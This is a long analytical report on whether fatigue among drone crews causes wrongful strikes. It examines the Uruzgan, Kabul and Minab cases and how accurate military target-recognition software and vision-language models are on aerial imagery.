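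All the pilots and sensor operators were within the Air Force's limits on flying hours, and those who flew more did not report more fatigue. A limit on flying hours does not account for when crews fly or how well they sleep between shifts.

The Air Force then changed the crews' schedule to give them more time to recover. About a year later, Tvaryanas and a colleague surveyed 66 crew members. *Fatigue in pilots of remotely piloted aircraft before and after shift work* (2009) reports that fatigue had not fallen significantly and that about half of those surveyed were tired enough for it to affect their work. The study relied on questionnaires, so it cannot show whether the crews' reactions had become faster.

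The largest surveys asked about burnout and distress. Psychologists usually measure burnout as emotional exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a loss of confidence in doing it well. It overlaps with sleepiness, but a good night's sleep may do little to relieve an operator's cynicism. For *Assessment of occupational burnout in United States Air Force Predator/Reaper “drone” operators*, Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues surveyed 1,094 operators, about half of those invited. *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford, 2018) cites earlier Air Force surveys in which 26% of active-duty operators reported high exhaustion and 17% high cynicism, compared with 14% and 7% in the Air National Guard and Reserve. In one survey, 20% of operators had high psychological distress.

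Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a survey of more than 800 drone crew members between 2009 and 2011, in which 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high stress. Crew members' stress and exhaustion had more to do with long, erratic schedules than with what they saw on screen. More staff would therefore be a plausible remedy, although people who feel overworked may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

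Scheiman and colleagues visited a Reaper squadron that had moved from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts because it was short-staffed. Crews worked five days and then had two off. The 72 volunteers, half of the squadron's crew members, filled in questionnaires before and after missions and gave interviews during them. More than half arrived at work at least moderately fatigued. By the end of a mission, 62% of pilots and 38% of sensor operators reported being very or extremely fatigued, and some feared falling asleep on the drive home.

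The volunteers also rated their own performance through the shift, from −3 (their worst) to +3 (their best).

| Average rating | At the start | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning shift | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Evening shift | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

By the crews' own ratings, an 8-hour shift would end before the worst of the decline. However, nobody checked those ratings against actual performance, and the study had no comparison group on 8-hour shifts. In the interviews, fatigue was most noticeable during quiet periods of surveillance, while a strike brought a rush of adrenaline. A crew may therefore feel wide awake when it fires, even if it was struggling to concentrate when it identified the target an hour earlier.

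These were all US Air Force crews who went home after work, and the most recent data are from 2016 and 2017. First-person-view pilots in Ukraine work in small teams near the front and have other reasons to lose sleep, so the percentages may not apply to them.

### From slow reactions to wrong targets

The Nellis tests link shift work to slower reactions, and the surveys link it to exhaustion. Neither finding shows that tired crews strike the wrong people. An operator who takes 30 milliseconds longer to press a button may still identify a man correctly, and several other people are supposed to check the identification.

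Other shift workers do seem able to trade speed for accuracy. Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, gave 17 controllers a three-minute reaction test before, during and after real shifts. Over 471 usable tests, responses slowed and lapses became more common as the shift went on, but complete misses remained rare. The controllers felt much sleepier at night, though most measures of their performance were not significantly worse than during the day. Even before work, they responded more slowly than a laboratory group who had been awake for 20 hours, which Drogoul and colleagues take as a sign of lasting fatigue. But the controllers averaged 42 years old and the laboratory group 23, so age may explain some of the gap.

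Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment closer to the work of drone crews. Barnes and Matz (1998) compared Army drone operators' performance on three-hour flights and on flights of eight to ten hours. Operators detected and recognised targets less well and reacted more slowly at night, but only on the long flights. This is good evidence that long night duty can impair the relevant skill, but it does not show whether operators missed more targets or misidentified more people.

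Wilson, Russell and Caldwell (2006), in *Performance and Psychophysiological Measures of Fatigue Effects on Aviation Related Tasks*, counted false identifications. They kept nine young adults awake for 28 to 29 hours and tested them every three hours, starting at 9 p.m. In one task, each participant supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. They searched radar images for targets, marked six in each image and gave the order to release weapons before a deadline. Half the images were easy, and the other half contained more decoys.

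Nobody marked a false target in the easy images. In the hard ones, false identifications were high in the last session, but also in the first, when everyone was fresh. They were lower in between, including at four and seven in the morning. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may still have been warming up in the first session, but admit that their other results do not fit this explanation well. The number of targets marked did not change significantly with sleep loss, but the same people's simple reaction times were clearly slowest at 7:40 in the morning.

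Nine people are too few to settle the matter, and they were not trained crews. Still, the experiment gives reason not to infer a rate of wrongful strikes from a reaction test. To establish the link, researchers would need records of sleep, working hours and identification errors, including errors caught before firing, for both tired and rested crews.

### More crews, better rest, drugs and monitoring

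Employing more people would allow shorter shifts and more days off without reducing the number of missions. Scheiman and colleagues recommend both more staff and a return to 8-hour shifts. The reasoning is strong, and the experiment by Barnes and Matz supports shorter duty at night, but none of the field studies compared a fully staffed squadron with a short-staffed one. Changing the schedule of existing staff looks less promising. In 2009, Tvaryanas and his colleague modelled feasible variations on the crews' schedule and found none significantly better than the one in use.

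Shorter turns mean more handovers, and crews can lose information at each one. Thompson and colleagues cite several military drone accidents that happened during handovers or resulted from them. They also cite a study of air traffic control in which mistakes were most frequent in the first 15 minutes after a controller took over. Barnes and Matz's operators preferred longer turns because they felt these gave them a better grasp of events on the ground. Swapping tasks within a crew, or staggering the changeovers so that someone always knows what has happened, might avoid some of this loss, but the studies of tired crews did not test either idea.

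The evidence for fixed shifts is weak. At Nellis, pilots and intelligence staff changed shifts every 7 to 14 days and sensor operators every 90 days. The fast rotators became more confused and low in mood over a shift, but reaction times did not differ significantly between the groups, and the fast rotators slept for a larger share of their time in bed. Because schedule depended on job, the effects of the two also can't be separated. Permanent night work should in theory let the body clock adjust, but only if people also sleep by day on their days off, which is hard for someone with a family at home.

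*Efficacy of Fatigue Countermeasures on Cognitive Performance and Operational Safety* (Alzahrani, Alessa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of military pilots and aircrew published since 2014 and found only seven that met its criteria, with between 12 and 75 participants each. None tested naps or work schedules, so for naps the review cites an experiment with drivers, in which a nap reduced sleepiness more than an active break did. In the 2009 survey of Predator crews, people who napped on duty were more likely to be seriously fatigued, but this is probably because tired people nap. The benefit of naps for drone crews has not yet been shown, but naps are easy to provide and sensible as long as someone else is watching the screen and the operator has time to wake up properly before making decisions.

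Stimulants have the best experimental support, and five of the seven studies in the review tested them. In a randomised trial with 30 people, Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues found that performance declined less overnight with 300 milligrams of caffeine, about three cups of coffee, than with a placebo. In another of their trials, with 32 people, both caffeine and the prescription drug modafinil improved reaction times, most of all in people who coped badly with lost sleep. But neither drug significantly reduced the share of signals people missed in a test combining tracking with vigilance, which is closer to an analyst's work than a reaction-time test is.

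The drugs also have limits. Fighter pilots on deployment reported benefits from modafinil on 95% of 192 flights, but they had no placebo for comparison. When Lewkowicz and a colleague kept 12 pilots awake for 27 hours, modafinil did not restore their flying accuracy. About two thirds of the Reaper crew members Scheiman and colleagues surveyed used caffeine during missions and were still exhausted. A stimulant may help an operator through one bad night, but it does not replace the lost sleep, and taking it late in a shift can make the next sleep worse.

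The Reaper squadron had also installed blue lights in its control stations to keep people alert. Most crew members preferred them to white light, but 87% noticed no reduction in fatigue.

Another approach is to detect fatigue and act before performance drops. The one monitoring study in the 2025 review tracked pilots' eyes to measure workload rather than fatigue. Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, tested how the body responds to sleep loss and workload together. Pupil width was especially sensitive to fatigue. The US Army hopes eventually to use such signals in helicopters, with software that would predict when a pilot's flying is about to deteriorate and automate more of the work.

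Pupil size is a promising measure of fatigue but not ready for deciding who is fit to judge a target. Pupils tend to narrow with fatigue and widen with mental effort, so a tired operator in the middle of a strike might look normal. Lighting also affects pupil size, and Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference in it between tests at 1:10 and 7:10 in the morning. A squadron could instead run each operator's sleep log through SAFTE before a shift and stand down anyone whose predicted effectiveness was too low. The squadron would then need a rested operator to take over.

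## What has caused misidentification in actual strikes

If tired or inattentive operators were a main cause of wrongful strikes, inquiries into them should describe crews who had stopped watching, or who became slow and confused late in a shift. Militaries seldom publish enough for outsiders to check this. The fullest record is of a US strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in February 2010, and there is a thinner record of a strike in Kabul in August 2021. In both cases, drone crews had watched the target for hours, and everyone killed was a civilian.

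### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February, a US Special Forces team and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers landed near the village of Khod to search for a bomb factory. They picked up radio messages calling Taliban fighters to gather for an attack. Shortly before 5 a.m., the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles five or six kilometres away, driving towards the village.

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), part of an essay drawn from the US Army's inquiry file, describes how quickly suspicion hardened. The gunship's infrared sensor showed the passengers only as hot spots. The controller on the ground, who relayed messages between the aircraft and the team's commander, had no video. He still declared the vehicles "bad" immediately, and within 20 minutes he was calling for all of them to be destroyed, along with everyone with them.

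A Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada then followed the vehicles for more than three and a half hours, looking mainly for weapons. The pilot later described about 200 glimpses of long, cylindrical objects. The inquiry counted three positive identifications of a weapon, possibly the same one each time, and rifles are common in rural Afghanistan anyway. The video was poor and usually showed only the lead pickup and part of the second vehicle. Men sat in the open back of the pickup, while the women and children rode out of sight in the other two vehicles.

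The crew often saw correctly what the passengers were doing but took it as a sign of guilt. When the passengers got out to pray at dawn, one of the crew remarked that this was what the Taliban do. Some of the men kept watch during stops, as nervous travellers might, and the crew took them for a commander's guards. When no weapons appeared, the crew supposed that the passengers were hiding them. After two fighter jets passed overhead, the vehicles turned west, away from the village, and the crew and the controller suspected an attempt to outflank the troops.

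This is confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence to fit a belief one already holds. It can produce near-certainty from evidence that supports neither conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts at even odds that the passengers are fighters, then sees them do five things that civilians would be just as likely to do. The odds should stay even. If the observer treats each of the five as twice as likely to come from fighters, the odds double five times, to 32 to 1, a probability of 97%.

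At 5:36 a.m. video analysts in Florida reported at least one child, and two minutes later they reported two. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the sensor operator swore in disbelief, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but not rifles. He told the controller about two "possible" children, who were described in later exchanges as a single adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The crew demanded stronger evidence of children than of rifles, when sparing civilians required the opposite.

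At about 7:10 the analysts wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the troops to be outflanking them. The crew never passed this on to the controller.

At the Special Forces command post in Kandahar, the officer on night duty had been in the job for three weeks and had little training. His three senior colleagues were asleep, and he saw no need to wake them. His replacement took over at 7:35, saw that the vehicles were moving away, and fetched a military lawyer, who found no sign of hostile intent. A colonel at another base pressed for a strike. He had not looked at a map and believed the vehicles were still approaching. The Kandahar staff decided to have helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. The commander on the ground did not know this. He thought the Taliban were about to surround his team, and he cleared two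 other helicopters to attack.

They destroyed all three vehicles at 8:46. The Army's investigators put the vehicles about 15 kilometres from the troops by then, while *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) gives 21. The first report of women in the wreckage came within six minutes. The passengers included students, shopkeepers and families. Most were from the Hazara minority and were travelling together because they feared the Taliban. The crew searched the wreckage for weapons and found none. The US Army later paid compensation for 23 deaths.

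Major General Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, blamed both the drone crew and the command posts. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) lists inaccurate reporting by the crew, who ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not hostile, and poor analysis by the command posts. Four officers received reprimands and two milder admonishments. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* recounts that one of McHale's investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed determined to confirm a target. The crew's squadron commander objected that the controller had been leaning towards a strike before the drone arrived. The timeline supports him, although the crew then reinforced the suspicion that the convoy was hostile when they could have tested it.

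None of the failings on the published list concerns fatigue, shift length or crew handover. McHale criticized the night staffing at Kandahar because the staff were inexperienced, not because they were tired. It was early morning in Afghanistan, but the crew in Nevada were working from about 4:40 to 8:15 p.m. the previous day, when people on normal hours are close to their most alert. The crew were still paying attention, though they spent much of that attention debating whether one vehicle was a Chevrolet, a Jeep or a Ford. There is no public record of how long they had been on duty or how they had slept.

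### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal, a US drone fired at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. The strike killed three men and seven children, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). One of the men, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, an Islamic State suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans at the airport. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), the drone's operators believed the car held Islamic State fighters and explosives. The Intercept (2021) reports that they had watched Ahmadi from the air for eight hours.

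Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike, and investigators interviewed 29 people. He found no violation of the law and attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). He also found that a child had been visible on the surveillance video minutes before the strike and that nobody had noticed (The Washington Times, 2021). The operators had therefore made both kinds of error, misidentifying Ahmadi and failing to detect a child.

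Said's full report is classified. After a lawsuit, the New York Times obtained 66 redacted pages from an earlier US Central Command inquiry, which the military never completed, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). Common Dreams reports the newspaper's main finding, that officials knew early on they had probably killed civilians. Without a transcript like the one from Uruzgan, outsiders cannot tell who, if anyone, questioned the identification before the strike.

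Said cautioned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from the one in Kabul. In Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, he calls it "very unique" because the operators had little time and faced a serious threat. The time pressure was real, but the bias he identified is unlikely to be peculiar to Kabul, because it also appears throughout the Uruzgan transcript, from a mission 11 years earlier with a different crew.

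The causes Said announced do not include fatigue, shift length or a change of crew. Eight hours is about a full shift for a drone crew, so either the same people watched until the end of a long shift or someone took over an identification that others had already made. Either could affect judgement, and the published findings do not establish which happened.

### The school in Minab, February 2026

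On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, the US military hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab with Tomahawk cruise missiles. A Tomahawk flies to a location planners chose beforehand, so this strike did not involve a drone crew misreading its video. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article relaying a Bloomberg investigation, says there were two missiles. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to the 182 given by Iranian state media.

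The Iranian school that was hit stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites satellite images showing that the school was inside the base until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. Anyone relying on information from before the wall was built would have taken the school for part of a military site.

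Within days of the strike on a school in Minab, Pentagon investigators were attributing it to a US "targeting error", according to Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026). By April they had sent their findings to Central Command, and an official told CNN that the failures went back years. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Some accounts suggest that the military had been warned. The Decoder, relaying American press reports, says staff missed a note identifying the site as a school. Press TV, an Iranian state outlet relaying CNN, says in *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) that commanders bypassed database warnings that their target information was old.

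In Bloomberg's September investigation, Erfan reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the military relied on an AI system, the Maven Smart System, to identify the campaign's most important targets and help match weapons to them. It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target, raised its priority or only displayed an old database entry, or how long anyone spent checking the result. In March, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played any role. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Newer satellite images showed the added walls and a separate entrance, but it is unclear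 whether anyone asked for them to be compared with the older ones.

The two explanations are compatible. People may have left a bad entry in the database for years, and others may then have trusted software to do checking that analysts used to do by hand. A rested reviewer with the same old information would probably have approved the target too.

### What counts across many strikes add

Three strikes are too few to show how common each cause is. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. The other half would include cases where nobody noticed civilians near a genuine target, or where civilians walked into the area after the weapon was launched.

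This makes false identification a major problem, but the figure gives little information about its causes, because a tired analyst, a blurred picture and a false tip from an informer would all count as "misidentification". The figure also covers incidents of every kind, not just drone strikes, and comes from a single war.

Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, used classified data to study air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 (emptywheel, *Researcher Exposes Government, Military Lies About Civilian Drone Deaths in Afghanistan*). He found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft (quoted in Common Dreams, 2013).

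The finding counts against the idea that hours of watching make drone strikes safer. But a tenfold difference does not mean that drone operators were ten times as bad at identifying people, because drones may have attacked different kinds of targets, perhaps more often individuals living among civilians. Drones also released only 278 of the 5,102 bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in Afghanistan in 2010, so the comparison is based on relatively few strikes. Counting by the aircraft that fired can also obscure the source of an error. It would attribute the Uruzgan strike to helicopters, although a drone crew supplied the identification.

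Lewis has also criticised how the military learns from its mistakes. In Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, he describes a cycle in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2009 in which commanders investigated an incident, changed the guidance and promised that it would not happen again, but it did. He credits a classified outside review, the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, with breaking the cycle. One obstacle to learning from the Uruzgan strike was that the rules for McHale's type of inquiry barred him from considering similar incidents. He could establish that this crew had resisted reports of children, but not whether other crews often did the same.

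### Which causes better image recognition could address

Recognition software would help with some of these causes much more than others.

| Cause | Example | Would better image recognition have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | The child on the Kabul video | Probably, if someone acted on the alert in time |
| Ambiguous images | "Cylindrical objects" in Uruzgan | Sometimes, if the picture held enough detail |
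| Confirmation bias | Prayer taken as a sign of the Taliban | Very little |
| Bad or old intelligence | The school in Minab | Not by itself; comparing images or records might have |
| Poor communication | The analysts' unheard doubts in Uruzgan | No |
| Permissive rules | A distant convoy treated as an imminent threat | No |

The strongest argument for software is that it could detect people whom operators miss. A program that searches the whole frame for people doesn't rely on an assumption about who is in the car, so it could have flagged the child in Kabul while the operators were concentrating on Ahmadi. But someone would still have had to act on the alert. In Uruzgan, trained analysts reported children three hours before the strike, and the crew disputed the report until it was changed to one adolescent.

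Ambiguous images are harder for software to interpret. The New York Times found an example in Pentagon records from Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015. American forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position and struck the building. The object was a child. A good program might have recognised a small person, but only if enough of the child's shape was visible. Software cannot recover detail the camera never recorded. It also cannot identify women in a vehicle outside the frame, so in Uruzgan a wider view would probably have helped more than a better classifier.

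Confirmation bias can cause misidentification even when there is no recognition error to correct. The Predator crew were right that the passengers were praying and that the vehicles had turned west, but they misinterpreted what this meant. An independent count of the children would have been useful evidence against the crew's belief, but the Florida analysts had already provided one.

For errors caused by old intelligence, a more promising kind of software would compare recent satellite images with those on file and point out changes such as a new wall, or check a target against public maps. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want such automated checks, with a person reviewing whatever the software flags. Crootof warns that a system working from the same bad data will produce wrong targets faster and make people more confident in them.

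Poor communication can lead to a mistaken strike even when an observer notices the evidence against it. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a 2011 Predator strike that killed two Americans. An analyst in Indiana had noticed that the supposed enemies were firing away from the Marines they were thought to be attacking, but the strike still went ahead. Better image recognition would only have duplicated the analyst's observation.

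The rules of engagement matter because they determine what an operator looks for. In Uruzgan they allowed an attack in self-defence against an imminent threat, which under the US definition need not be immediate. McHale found no breach of the rules, even though the vehicles were driving away. Holder argues that the crew treated the rules as a list of things to find (weapons, men of fighting age and tactical manoeuvres) and never seriously considered that the passengers might be travellers. This is an interpretation of one transcript, as Holder acknowledges, but it fits the crew's conversation well.

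Changing the rules can also reduce harm without new technology. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, tightened the conditions for air strikes in July 2009. Over the next 12 months, civilian casualties caused by US and allied forces fell by 28% and deaths from air strikes fell by more than 33%, according to research cited in Geographical Imaginations. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and the Uruzgan strike took place under the new rules.

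### Why fatigue could be missing from the reports

An inquiry is unlikely to find fatigue unless the investigators ask about it. McHale's file contains 57 interviews, and Holder notes that almost all began with questions about the rules of engagement. The released version has no testimony from the sensor operator who spent hours interpreting the picture, or from the person who relieved him. The sensor operator has one of the most important jobs in the crew, and the effect of this handover on the identification is unknown.

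A US Air Force report on a Predator that crashed in Afghanistan in October 2009 treats two crews as involved in the accident, because it happened shortly after one replaced the other. Strike inquiries could also record when crews changed over, and how long each person had been awake.

Fatigue can also contribute to errors that investigators attribute to something else. If a tired analyst gives up an argument about whether a figure is a child, investigators would record poor communication. An operator may also be too tired to think beyond the first explanation, which investigators would call confirmation bias. There is no evidence that this happened in Uruzgan or Kabul, but the published findings could not have revealed it.

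Even a thorough inquiry into one strike cannot measure the effect of fatigue, because tired crews also carry out many strikes correctly. Say tired crews conduct 40% of all strikes but 60% of the wrongful ones. These are invented figures. The risk of a wrongful strike for a tired crew, relative to a rested one, would be

(0.60/0.40) ÷ (0.40/0.60) = 2.25

If tired crews made mistakes only as often as rested ones, 56% of their wrongful strikes, or a third of all wrongful strikes, would not happen. Yet investigators could examine each case separately and correctly report bias, a poor picture or a message that never arrived. The effect of fatigue would appear only when someone compared the wrongful strikes with a large number of ordinary ones.

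## How target recognition software works and where it fails

Software could have flagged the child in the Kabul video, but only if its training had included people that small filmed from above and its settings allowed weak detections to appear on the screen. Whether it can make up for an inattentive operator therefore depends in large part on how it was trained and configured before the flight.

### From video to an alert

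Target recognition software is trained on sensor data, such as daylight or infrared video, satellite images or radar. People draw a box round every object of interest in thousands of these images and give each box a class, such as "truck" or "person". A neural network, which is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, then produces its own boxes and classes for the same images. A training procedure changes the numbers little by little until the network's output closely matches the human labels, without anyone writing a rule for what a truck looks like.

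Accurately labelled training images are expensive. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, says that one algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 of them. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, and it led to the Maven Smart System. Manson told The Wire China that the programme first used volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent. Some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. The US agency that now oversees part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Labelling is a long, dull visual task, so the training data can introduce some of the human lapses that the software is supposed to remove.

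Once trained, the network takes a frame of video and returns a list of boxes around the objects it detects, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. It might label the man digging at the roadside "person, 0.83" and a shape further up the road "truck, 0.41". The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold its developers or users have chosen. With a threshold of 0.5, the operator sees a box round the man but none round the truck.

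A detector that treats each frame separately may find a man in one frame and miss him in the next. An early version of Maven had this fault in Somalia, as Manson recounts in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The boxes marking detections flickered on and off and appeared around everything, and the analysts soon stopped using the software.

A tracker reduces the flicker by linking detections across frames and passing on only those that persist. Suppose a detector finds a real truck in 80% of frames and mistakes a certain rock for a truck in 10%. If the tracker requires at least three detections in five frames, it passes on the truck 94% of the time and the rock 0.9%. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which they rarely are. A rock that looks like a truck in one frame will probably look like one a thirtieth of a second later. Tracking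 also gets harder when the video has few frames per second or trees block the view. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) describes a test of tracking under these conditions, built from 18,421 frames of drone footage posted online.

The last step is to show the operator an alert. Maven's developers had to choose, for its alerts, between drawing a box round a person and covering him with a coloured blob, which might hide a weapon on his shoulder.

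### Precision, recall and the threshold

Engineers describe a detector's errors with two ratios:

precision = correct alerts / all alerts

recall = targets found / all targets

Recall is the hit rate, H, under another name. Precision is new, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the software. If *p* is the share of observed objects that are targets and F is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

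In a hypothetical case, 10,000 vehicles use a road and 10 of them are targets. The software has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so on average it flags 9.5 of the 10 targets and about 200 of the other 9,990 vehicles. Fewer than 5% of its alerts are for actual targets, even though it classifies 98% of all the vehicles correctly.

The table shows how the trade-off between misses and false alarms, which a human observer also faces, affects the software's precision. Only the threshold changes between rows, while the software's sensitivity stays at a d′ of 3.7.

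| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Targets flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 8.5% | 9.9 | about 850 | 1% |
| Low | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | about 200 | 4.5% |
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 8 | about 21 | 27% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 5 | about 1 | 82% |

The tolerable number of false alerts depends on what an alert triggers. If it only makes an operator look again, 200 false alerts among 10,000 vehicles may be acceptable if the program misses almost nothing. If it releases a weapon, even at the strictest setting the program would attack about one wrong vehicle for every five right ones and miss half of the real targets. Like a human operator, the program should also flag a "possible child" on weaker evidence than a "possible tank".

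The base rate also makes published precision figures hard to apply, because test images usually contain many targets and most roads have few. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were targets, the software in the second row would have a precision of 98% instead of 4.5%.

### Measured accuracy in 2026

Researchers usually count a detection as correct if its box overlaps the human-drawn one by a set amount. They measure overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and commonly require at least 0.5. To avoid depending on one confidence threshold, they lower it step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve, called average precision (AP). A perfect detector scores 100%. A stricter version averages AP over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

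In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from a group of European defence companies and research institutes, used both versions of the measure to test eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 military images filmed in France and Norway. The images showed people, cars and military vehicles such as tanks, some of them partly hidden by trees or rain. The detectors only had to find each object and label it a person or a vehicle, but none had been trained on military images. The best had an AP of 29.3%. On small objects filmed from the air, none scored above 10% on the stricter measure. They did far better on people who appeared large in the images, where every detector scored at least 58% before any extra training.

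The low scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. A detector that found a tank but left the gun barrel outside its box could fail the overlap test, though the missing barrel would hardly matter to an operator. The scores also measure the performance of free software that an army could download. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still essential, and an army with its own stock of images should do better.

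More training will not solve the problem of size. "Small" in this test meant less than 32 by 32 pixels, and the detectors worked on images 640 pixels across. If such an image covers 200 metres of ground, each pixel covers about 31 centimetres, so a six-metre truck is 19 pixels long, while a one-metre rifle is three pixels long and much less than a pixel wide. Zooming in until the image covers 20 metres makes the rifle 32 pixels long, but leaves a child standing 15 metres from the man in the centre out of view. Software can also cut a large frame into tiles and examine each at full size, but this takes more computing and cannot add detail the camera did not record.

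In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) used 1,700 military images taken by drones, with seven classes including soldiers, tanks and artillery. They altered the images to imitate greyscale, thermal and night-vision cameras, and light fog with some blur, then trained and tested a small, fast detector on each version. Across the versions, 62% to 75% of detections were correct (precision), and the detector found 56% to 67% of the objects (recall). Both figures were lowest with fog and blur, where the detector missed nearly 45% of objects and 38% of its detections were wrong.

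The "thermal" pictures were ordinary photographs in false colours, with no information about heat, so that result is a poor guide to real infrared cameras. The ranking also depended on the measure used. Greyscale had the best balance of precision and recall at one threshold but the lowest average precision (AP), which is a reason to distrust any single accuracy figure.

Newer models combine images with language, so an operator can ask a question in words instead of relying on a fixed list of object classes. Most were trained on ordinary photographs. *UAV-VL-R1* (2025) explains that they often do much worse on aerial images, where the same object can appear at very different sizes, objects can block one another from view, and there are few clues to what is happening.

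*RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2026) tested 30 such models on drone photographs of civilian vehicles taken in 2026. The 17 tasks included counting vehicles, judging distances and finding the same vehicle in a second photograph. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 59.9 out of 100. It scored 96.8 at finding a vehicle again from another viewpoint, which would help a crew that has lost sight of a car. However, the photographs were matched mainly by the vehicles' positions, so this task did not test whether a model can follow a car that drives away. GPT-6 Astra scored only 26.3 at naming a vehicle's make and model, even after combining answers from several photographs. The scoring accepted only exact names, which probably lowered that figure.

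GPT-6 Astra ran at the lowest of five settings for reasoning effort, so these scores are not its limit. On a smaller set of questions about where the camera was in relation to a vehicle, its score rose from 57 at the lowest setting to 77 at the highest. The three models that specialised in aerial and satellite images came last, with 8.3 or less, so exposure to views from above evidently doesn't guarantee skill at this kind of task.

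Even the best models did worse on steep and distant views. Zhou and colleagues compared 12 of them in detail, and all 12 did worse with the camera pointing straight down than with it angled down at 30 degrees. GPT-6 Astra scored about 16 points lower on flights at 80 to 120 metres than on flights below 40 metres. A Reaper flies far higher but has a powerful zoom lens, so these results do not apply to it directly.

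Models of this kind can also be slow. The best model that Zhou and colleagues timed on a single data-centre processor took about eight seconds per question, while Shuvo and colleagues' small detector needed about a hundredth of a second per image. An eight-second wait is acceptable for an analyst who wants a second opinion on a parked truck, but too long for the pilot of a first-person-view drone.

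### New terrain, weather and seasons

A detector learns whatever distinguished the classes in its training images, which can include the background, so its accuracy can fall when the background changes. Maven's first field version went to the Middle East in December 2017, and a week into combat trials it identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Models that later succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

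After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Maven could not recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off. According to Bloomberg figures from this period, cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow. The figures do not include false-alarm rates. Manson also reports that the programme struggled to judge its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy.

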